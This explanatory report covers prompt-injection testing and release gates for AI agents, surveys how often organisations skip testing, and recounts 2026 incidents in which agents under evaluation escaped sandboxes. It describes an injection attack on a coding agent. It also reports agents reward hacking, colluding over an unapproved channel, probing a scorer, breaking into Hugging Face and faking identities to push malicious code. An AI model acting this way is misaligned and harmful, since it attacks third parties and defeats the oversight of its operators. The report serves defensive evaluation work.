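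Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's comparison with other models, in which prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were all independent, this result would leave an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate.

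TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August figures for GPT-5.6 and notes that they don't estimate the chance of a real breach. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, while the table shows the share that succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% and 20.0% come from different attacks with different numbers of attempts, so they don't conflict. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers and found the same difficulty in all of them.

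Independent results avoid some of this, because one organisation attacks every model in the same way. In Gray Swan's later public tracker, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such figures can help the shop choose a model, but they come from tests that did not include the shop's refund tool, credentials or customers' emails.

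### Programs, people and outside testers

Automated attacks cost little per attempt once the tool works, and the team can rerun them after every repair. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses eight teams of two attacking agents. Each agent gets 20 tries, for at most 320 per scenario. The paper reports the share of scenarios that resist a given number of adaptive attempts, which is more useful for a release decision than an average over single attempts. It tested Gemini models with their outside defences switched off, so its results describe the models alone. A shop should leave its defences on because it is testing the complete agent.

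People are slower, but they found attacks in Nasr and colleagues' scenarios that the search program missed. They can also draw on knowledge of the business. Someone who knows the shop might forward a genuine refund confirmation with one line changed, or write on the day a courier goes on strike. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that existing red-teaming methods don't scale, and gives this as the reason for building an automated attacker. OpenAI uses the tool to find and fix weaknesses, so a low attack success rate against GPT-Red may partly reflect fixes aimed at that particular attacker.

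Competitions are a cheap way to collect varied attacks from people, for organisations that can run them. Prizes in the 2025 competition came to about ten cents per attempt and $2.77 per successful attack. In the later one, $40,000 in prizes paid for 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.63 each. These sums leave out staff, computing and the many hours put in by people who won nothing. A kitchen shop couldn't attract 464 attackers, and would more likely pay a specialist for a few days.

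Outside testers may be people, programs or both. They cost more than the shop's own staff and need time to learn its systems, but they have no launch date to meet and may have seen the same fault elsewhere. Their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to attack. If their contract covers only the chat window, they won't find faults in the order database. Developers have started to sponsor broader tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes recurring Gray Swan competitions and a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against agent products in their production form.

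### Attacks outside the test

Even a careful commissioned test can miss an important attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to test the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were.

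Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then attacked the agent and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He asked it to summarise a web page, and his attack never told it to do anything harmful. The page's server refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried another tool, received a compressed archive and unpacked it. It wouldn't run the unknown program inside and wrote a short script of its own. But it ran that script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had placed a file with the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded his file instead.

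Repeating the 72 scenarios any number of times would not have found this, because the statistical bound covers only attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test. A pass also covers only the version the team tested, so a new model or tool requires another test.

### Models that recognise a test

Agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns. The refund agent might become more cautious if its input looked like a test, for example because every customer was called "Test User" and every order dated from that morning. The shop would then measure a lower attack success rate than it would see in service.

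The current evidence comes largely from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The revised card tells readers to weigh good results against the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

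The company's warning about its own flagship model is notable, but it concerns tests of the model's general conduct, not of customer-support agents under attack. A model may write about a grader without acting differently because of it, and another model may react to the same cues without mentioning them. How much reacting to these cues changes prompt-injection rates is unknown.

The shop can make the test harder to recognize by using realistic names, prices, spelling mistakes and order histories. The Directorate also recommends varying the timing of evaluations and whether other agents are present. After launch, the shop can compare the agent's refund requests with those it made in the test, while an employee still approves each one. The payment service's limits work the same way whether or not the model recognizes a test, which is another reason to put the strictest conditions there.

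### The refund agent's release gate

The release gate turns the criteria from the planning stage into tests with results that stop the launch. The shop's version might be:

| Condition | Evidence | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| The payment limits hold | Direct requests on both sides of every limit, and all the attack runs | One payment on a stranger's order, to another card or above £50 per order |
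| No more than 1% of injections get an unjustified refund within the limits | 300 different attacks, with no employee approving refunds | One such refund |
| People who adapt their attacks can't exceed the limits | Two testers revise their attacks for three days | Any loss outside the limits |
| The agent does its job | 200 ordinary tickets | More than ten wrong decisions |
| Faults stay contained | Tool failures, ambiguous orders and endless errors | A double refund, or a loop that the program doesn't stop |
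| Staff can stop refunds | A timed drill | More than five minutes |
| The tested and released versions match | Version numbers in the logs | Any difference |

The team runs the 300 attacks without an employee approving refunds, although the plan requires one at launch. An attentive employee might catch every bad refund, which would hide how often the attacks succeed against the model. The shop will need that rate when it considers letting the agent pay refunds alone, and the Directorate advises testing at different levels of autonomy. The team should then run some attacks with the employee in place, to see whether a persuasive summary gets a false claim approved.

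If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the observed rate is 0.33%, but the 95% upper bound rises to about 1.6%, so the agent fails the 1% limit. The team could have planned a test that allowed one success, but it would have needed 473 attacks to meet the same limit. It shouldn't add 173 attacks after seeing the failure, because a team that keeps extending a test until it passes will accept bad agents more often than the stated 5%. After a repair, the team starts again with new attacks, including some unseen by the engineers who made the repair.

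An agent that passes the test still poses a real risk. If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, an attacker who sends 50 independent emails has about a 39% chance of getting at least one unjustified refund. At 2%, the chance is 64%. This risk is tolerable because the payment service limits each success to £50 on the attacker's own order. If a single success could empty the shop's account, 300 clean trials would be far too few.

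The head of security decides whether to release the agent and signs the decision, along with a list of the attacks that worked and the risks that remain. They may refuse even if every condition is met, for instance because the testers ran out of time. If a condition isn't met and the head of customer service still wants to launch, the shop can narrow the agent's task instead of relaxing the threshold. It could launch the agent without the refund tool while the engineers repair the part that failed.

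## How often testing before release is skipped, and why

None of the main surveys asks whether organisations attacked a complete agent, with its real tools and permissions, before releasing it. They ask about related practices, such as whether a company assesses AI tools before using them or checks the quality of an agent's answers. Together, the surveys are good evidence that many organisations skip testing before release. The evidence that this is the most common gap in agent security is weaker, because many organisations also don't know which AI systems they have or what those systems can access.

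### Who measured what

The broadest survey is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consulting firm Accenture. Three studies led by university researchers look at agents more directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what developers publish about their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and a survey of people who run agents. Some of its researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies supported the work with gifts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and tests of open-source agents.

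Other figures come from companies that sell testing or monitoring, and alarming results help them sell it. LangChain, which sells tools for monitoring and evaluating agents, conducted the survey *State of Agent Engineering*. Pentera (2026), which sells automated penetration testing, commissioned a survey of large American companies. Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* reports a survey by HackerOne, which sells testing by outside security researchers. Help Net Security's *Security testing was built for a slower world* summarises a 2026 report from Aikido Security, which sells security tools for software teams.

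| Source | Subject | Sample and date | Question or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | AI in general | 804 executives, academics and other security leaders in 92 countries, August to October 2025 | Whether the organisation has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" | 64% yes |
| Staufer and colleagues | Agents | 30 prominent products, up to December 2025 | What developers publish about safety and testing | 25 publish no internal safety results |
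| Pan and colleagues | Agents | Interviews with 20 teams and a survey covering 86 deployed systems, April to November 2025 | How teams evaluate their agents | 15 of the 20 teams have no benchmark set |
| Dai and colleagues | Agents | 157 open-source projects, May 2026 | Safeguards and tests visible in each project | Adversarial tests are rare |
| LangChain | Agents | 1,340 people, November to December 2025 | Whether they monitor and evaluate agents | 89% monitor, 52.4% evaluate on test sets |
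| Pentera | AI in general | 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees, December 2025 | "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?" | 52% include AI systems |
| Stephens | AI in general | 303 security leaders, January to February 2026 | Whether most of their AI systems undergo formal security testing | 66% yes |
| Help Net Security | All software | Not stated | Whether organisations validate security on every release | 21% do |

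### How large the gap is

The World Economic Forum's 64% is up from 37% a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from who answered, because neither sample was random and the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* had only 321 qualified respondents. Two random samples of this size would be very unlikely to differ this much by chance alone.

The question also covers any process, from a form asking a supplier whether it encrypts data to a week of attacks on the finished agent. In the 2026 survey, 40% reported periodic reviews and 24% a single assessment, which leaves 36% with no process. The share that never attacks its agents before release is probably higher, since some of the other 64% will have checked only paperwork.

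Stephens compares HackerOne's 66% with the 94% of organisations that added AI systems in the previous year, and calls the difference a coverage gap. But the two figures measure different things, and a company that adds a system and tests it can count towards both. The 66% may also overstate how much testing companies do, because a company that tests eight of its ten systems counts towards it, even if its refund agent is one of the two it doesn't test.

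Pentera's survey is the best evidence against the claim. In addition to the 52% who have penetration testers test their AI systems, 68% said their red teams or other attack tests covered prompt injection, and only 4% had added no AI-related scenarios. These answers are hard to reconcile unless many red teams attack AI systems that the penetration testers don't test. The list of scenarios also included phishing emails written by AI, which test employees, so some of the work reported by the other 96% has nothing to do with agents. Pentera also didn't ask when the tests happen, and a company that tests once a year could launch an agent in February and first attack it in November.

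The studies of agents themselves are less encouraging. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 products. Four had a system card for the agent itself rather than its model, and nine reported capability benchmark scores. But developers can test without publishing the results, and the researchers relied on public information and corrections from the companies, only four of which offered substantive comments. The Index therefore shows that customers usually can't tell whether an agent was tested, but it is much weaker evidence of how often testing was skipped.

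Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no prepared set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system with real users. These methods can reveal a problem only after people have started using the agent. Some teams also had experts check answers during development, but the teams interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. These teams may be better organised than most, because they were running pilots or working agents and many came through the researchers' professional contacts.

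Dai and colleagues come closest to testing the claim, because they looked at the tests developers had written. Most checked that basic functions worked. Few covered hostile input, the limits of what the agent was allowed to do, or failures spread over several tool calls. Safeguards were much more common than these tests. In 152 projects, the agent had several routes to similar powers, and 142 of those projects had some kind of approval control while 106 had sandboxing. Developers may also have tested privately, and the study covers only projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks.

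In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, says many teams test how an agent handles ordinary requests, and far fewer test how it handles poisoned documents, ambiguous instructions or failing tools. This is one consultant's impression, but it fits what the researchers found in the code.

Aikido's 21% is the most dramatic figure but the least informative about agents. The other 79% would include a team that tests a product thoroughly by attacking it before launch but skips the check on a small update a month later.

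### Whether monitoring and identity gaps are as large

In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some form of observability, meaning records of what an agent does, while 52.4% ran evaluations on test sets. The gap shrinks to about ten percentage points if observability has to include tracing individual steps and tool calls, which 62% could do. Among respondents with agents in service, 94% had some observability and 22.8% did no evaluation.

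The evaluations in this survey mostly concern quality, such as whether an answer is accurate and follows company policy. A team could run them every day without trying an injection, and could record every tool call without looking for attacks. The survey supports the view that builders monitor more than they test, but it doesn't measure how much of either is for security.

Organisations also struggle to keep track of the AI systems they use. About two-thirds of Pentera's respondents reported limited visibility into how many AI systems their company was using, and none claimed full visibility. In HackerOne's survey, 55% said they fully tracked unsanctioned AI use. On these figures, incomplete tracking is at least as common as missing testing. It is also one cause of missing testing, because a security team can't test an agent it doesn't know about.

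There is less evidence on identity and permissions. Dai and colleagues judged that credentials could leak through configuration in 155 projects. Of these, 102 had permission or policy controls and 99 had ways to manage or hide secrets, so roughly a third lacked each. Pentera cites SailPoint, which sells identity management, as finding that only 54% of professionals were fully aware of the data their agents could access. Missing adversarial tests seem more common than missing permission controls in open-source agents. No survey here compares the two closely enough to rank them among large companies.

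### What researchers study

A shortage of research on attacks doesn't explain the gap. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 papers on agent security and related engineering by phase of work and counted 19 on testing, 20 on operation, 7 on deployment and 5 on implementation. A paper could evidently count more than once, since the counts for all eight phases add up to 92. They also note that most of the operation papers touch on the subject only in passing.

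Much of the testing research measures how often attacks succeed. None of the ten benchmarks in the review measured whether an agent went beyond its declared permissions, how quickly someone could withdraw them, or how long recovery took. Only one of the 50 papers drew directly on deployment experience. A team can easily download hundreds of attacks but will find much less help deciding whether the results justify a release.

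### Release pressure

The surveys had no direct question about why teams skipped a security test before release, so the evidence on causes is indirect. In Aikido's survey, 84% of teams that deploy several times a day said penetration-test findings were often or always out of date by the time they arrived, compared with 26% of teams that deploy monthly or less. Anton Osika, chief executive of the AI software company Lovable, complains in the article of "testing a system that no longer exists". Agents also change often. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another vendor survey, found that 70% of regulated companies and 41% of unregulated ones updated the software behind their agents at least every three months.

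The kitchen shop can reduce this problem by matching the test to the change. A program can rerun the stored attacks and the forbidden refund requests after every change, even a new sentence in the instructions. This catches old faults that return but reveals little about new attacks. The two human testers would come back only for a new model, tool, permission or source of text. If that happened four times a year and each tester worked three days each time, they would spend a total of 24 working days a year on testing. Someone would also have to maintain the automated attacks.

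Delay may do less harm than managers fear. Letting the agent pay refunds on its own would save the shop 50 minutes a day, so launching ten working days late would use just over eight more hours of an employee's time. The pressure to launch on time is much stronger at a company that has promised customers a date or expects the agent to do the work of a whole department.

### Security teams that can't stop a release

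Only a third of the security teams in Aikido's survey had both the authority to stop a release and responsibility for the consequences. Testing may not be anyone's main job, either. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents in commercial use, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies, 70.4% of which relied on developers to test as a side task. The survey is small and concerns testing in general, but a developer with a feature to finish has a reason to put off testing it.

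The remedy is a release gate with a technical lock. The shop's engineers can withhold the live payment credential until the head of security has signed the decision, so the launch can't go ahead just because the planned date has arrived. This adds little engineering work. The larger drawback is that a sound agent may have to wait while the head of security is ill or on holiday, so the shop also needs a deputy with the same power to refuse. The two managers will sometimes disagree, and the chief executive has to accept that the head of security may win.

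### Scarce expertise

Pentera asked, "What are your 2 biggest barriers to securing your AI ecosystem today?" Half of the respondents chose a lack of internal expertise and 17% chose limited budget. Respondents could choose only two barriers, so some of the other 83% may also have lacked money. Their companies are also large, with penetration-testing budgets averaging about $300,000 a year, and small businesses might well choose budget more often. The result also suits Pentera commercially, because it describes customers who can pay but lack the skill to do the work themselves.

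Other sources also report a lack of expertise. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of respondents named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cybersecurity, a related but different task. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that many businesses lack expertise in AI engineering and governance.

Any developer who can use the payment service can check that it refuses the forbidden refund requests, even without AI expertise. This takes perhaps an afternoon and covers the failures that would cost the shop most. Attacking the model takes more skill, so the shop might hire a specialist for a few days and save the attacks for later automated runs. Specialists could become harder to book, because 54% of HackerOne's respondents planned to start using outside AI testers within a year.

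### Agents that employees set up themselves

Self-service tools let people create agents without a software project, so there is no release that anyone would think to test. In the Agent Index, eight of the 13 enterprise platforms let users assemble an agent on a visual canvas. In HubSpot's Breeze, users fill in fields in a ready-made prompt. An employee at the shop could use a similar product to connect an agent to the support inbox in an afternoon, using their own login. The tracking figures from Pentera and HackerOne suggest that security teams would miss some of these agents, but neither survey measures how many went untested.

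Banning such tools would probably push people towards others the company can't see. A more workable rule lets employees build agents that only read low-risk data, and requires them to register an agent before it can send, spend or delete anything. Administrators can enforce the rule by withholding those permissions on the platform. Someone has to review the requests, and if a review takes three weeks, employees will look for a way around it.

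### No realistic test environment

Pan and colleagues describe teams that spent months collecting and labelling data for their tests. A standard benchmark was no use to one team that builds voice agents, because the tools and local dialogue were different for every customer. Mistakes by an agent that handled insurance approvals might become known only when someone lost money or a patient's approval arrived late.

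Much of this difficulty lies in judging whether an agent's answer is right, which is often easier in a security test. For example, refunding a stranger's order is wrong whatever the email said. The shop still has to build the copy of its systems and fill it with realistic data. In the study, four of the five teams that built benchmarks used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The shop could do the same with last month's emails, after replacing customers' names, addresses and order details.

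Keeping a test copy of the live system up to date may cost more than building it. If an engineer widens a permission on the live system but not on the copy, the agent may pass a test it should have failed. An organisation that can't afford to copy everything should start with the tools that can spend money, send messages or delete data.

### No agreed pass mark

In Pentera's survey, 30% of respondents named unclear testing methods as one of their two biggest barriers. In *AlphaEval*'s survey, seven of the 27 companies (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria. The ETSI standard sets no pass mark. Without a pass mark, a team might find that 3% of injections succeed and not know whether that should stop the launch.

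Each organisation can set its own pass mark in advance, as the shop did, based on how much harm a successful attack would do. A strict mark will also reject some good agents. Under the shop's rule of no successes in 300 attacks, an agent with a true attack success rate of 0.2%, well below the 1% limit, would still fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). With 473 attacks and one success allowed, the same agent would fail about 24% of the time, so reducing these false alarms requires more testing.

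### Reliance on the vendor's tests

A customer may assume that the vendor has already done the testing. Su says companies that lack expertise rely heavily on vendors and partners. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety, evaluation and social-impact fields on enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot reports that the firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test of Breeze, but doesn't give the method or results. Several platforms also leave customers to set up their own guardrails, so the vendor and the customer may each assume the other has tested them.

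The customer still has to test its own side, ideally using the vendor's results. This testing could take several days. A small shop has little power to make a large vendor disclose anings. If the vendor refuses, the shop can compensate by giving the agent less access, but that may make the agent less useful.

### Testing or containment

Some teams have a better reason for testing lightly, because they restrict the agent so much that a successful attack should do little harm. One agent that Pan and colleagues studied writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the live system. Another has only the permissions of the person using it. Interviewed teams said such designs gave them security implicitly. Most of the agents in the survey also take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half serve the company's own employees.

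The argument for containment is strong because, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out, no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and combinations of tools. A spending limit in the payment service works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the shop has one week for security, it should build that limit before writing 300 malicious test emails.

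For the lowest-risk agents, containment may be almost enough. Suppose the shop's buyers want a weekly summary of public product reviews from an agent that has no private data and cannot act. A fake review could mislead them into ordering too many kettles, but they would see sales figures before placing the order. A week of testing the agent with simulated attacks would cost more than it could save. Someone should confirm that the agent has no other access, then let the buyers use it.

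Containment can fail too, and a team that never tests it won't know. Dai and colleagues warn that a control on one way of doing something may not cover another way of doing it. For example, a coding agent might need approval to edit a file with its editing tool but not to change the same file with a typed command. At the shop, a programming mistake that disabled the ownership check would let an attacker trigger refunds on every recent order, not just their own. A single test request for a refund on someone else's order would reveal the mistake.

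Teams also overestimate what some limits do. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, says in TechTarget that "instruction is not containment". Read-only access can still be risky. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, and the EchoLeak researchers showed how an attacker could steal data through an assistant that changed no records.

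Nor can containment supply the attack success rate that the shop needs before it lets the agent pay refunds alone.

Hunt suggests that an agent's freedom should depend on its blast radius, how easily people can reverse its actions, and how well they can observe it. The same considerations can set the amount of testing. For the shop, a reasonable minimum would be:

| Agent | Worst likely result | Test before release |
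|---|---|---|
| Summarises public reviews for the buyers | A poor stock order | Confirm that it has no other data or tools |
| Drafts replies from customer records for staff to send | Customers' data leaks | Try every route by which data could leave, and attack the drafts with injected emails |
| Pays refunds within limits in the payment service | Many small false refunds | The full release gate |
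| Pays any amount on any order | The loss of every refundable payment | None until engineers have narrowed its access |

These categories depend on what an agent can access, which someone can change in a minute. If the buyers later give the review agent the shop's sales figures and let it email suppliers, it will meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and a hidden instruction in a public review could make it send the figures to a competitor. The shop should therefore reconsider the agent's category and the test that goes with it whenever someone adds a tool, a data source or a permission.

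## How AI laboratories test, and what went wrong in 2026

AI laboratories, the developers of the most capable models, may run thousands of tests before a release. In 2026, agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems. A release gate could not have prevented this, because the damage happened during testing.

### How a laboratory decides on release

A laboratory first sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as hacking skill, that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, and Google's are in its Frontier Safety Framework. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders from across the company assesses each frontier model's abilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work.

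Laboratories use internal tests to estimate how close a model is to a threshold. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switches off the filters that block hacking requests when it runs ExploitGym, because a blocked model would seem less capable than it is.

Laboratories also hire outside evaluators such as Irregular, a security-testing company with offices in Israel and the United States. Before a release, Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more, comparing the new model with at least one other.

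The laboratory then publishes a system card or model card, though sometimes late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite earlier promises to disclose its risk assessments. Google replied that the card was coming and that it had tested the model before release. It may well have done so, but customers couldn't check the testing for themselves.

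Some laboratories also write out their argument that a model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case. Anthropic's risk reports are similar, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviews some of them. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as well as a revised version.

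Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the laboratory. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's argument that its models pose very little catastrophic risk through automated research. This gives the people deciding on a release less reason to be confident, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

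### Risk before release

Models can also do harm while a laboratory is training them, testing them or using them for its own work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. If it earns the reward by getting around a restriction, training makes it more likely to do so again.

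Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic had chosen the environments for their flaws, and another model simulated the results of every tool call. The experiment therefore shows that such training can cause this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to any real incident.

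A safety case written before a major training run would cover some of these risks. One written only before release would come too late, and might never cover a model kept for internal use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

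According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

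The attack followed two months of warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service, which failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline |
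| 7 July | | Resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message channel, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed the known security flaws and let testing resume without finding out why the agents were exploiting them.

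By both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the attack grew out of tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, which gave the agents a strong incentive to look for other routes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the expected answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found it.

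OpenAI later found that its production instructions and controlling software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so they may do less well against a kind of attack that nobody has studied.

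METR's investigation was independent within limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR writes that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's own response, so what is known about the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

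### Three laboratories and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Irregular had provided the test environment, and Anthropic's instructions told the models that it was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it was connected to the internet.

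In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after identifying the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

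Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed an intrusion. Anthropic later said it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved (1 − 0.99⁶).

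The full review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The batch included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence to fit what they already believed and their willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

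Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the environment problem Anthropic had disclosed.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, traces the problem to a single scenario in which an invented company's name matched a real web address. Anthropic writes that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, so Irregular's explanation seems to fit the four Opus 4.7 runs better than the other two incidents. Both companies agree that internet access was open by mistake. Because several laboratories use the same contractor, one such mistake could affect them all.

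### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

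The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI can't yet determine when, or how clearly, they recognised that they were dealing with real people.

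Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). This is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. Because AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation, general security monitoring detected the activity from unusual outgoing traffic.

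### How to run a test safely

Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to allow a connection only to the model. It also asks them to verify these restrictions before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

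OpenAI is adding separate network controls around both the sandbox and the larger computing cluster, so that one broken control isn't enough to let an agent out. It is also restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach from inside.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. A test without it could underestimate what a model can do. That is a good reason to allow access in some tests, but only if someone can watch the run and stop it. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

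Live monitoring need not distort the results of a hacking test if the monitor steps in only when an agent leaves its permitted targets. A filter that blocked every hacking attempt would change what the test measures. Anthropic now uses a classifier that can block an escape attempt before it happens, end the task and alert a person. Irregular points out that almost everything in the logs of a hacking test looks suspicious, so an ordinary security monitor would raise constant false alarms. The monitor therefore has to be configured with the systems the agent may attack.

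Every test also needs a named owner with authority to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may approve a restart.

These pauses will sometimes interrupt expensive work needlessly, and staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

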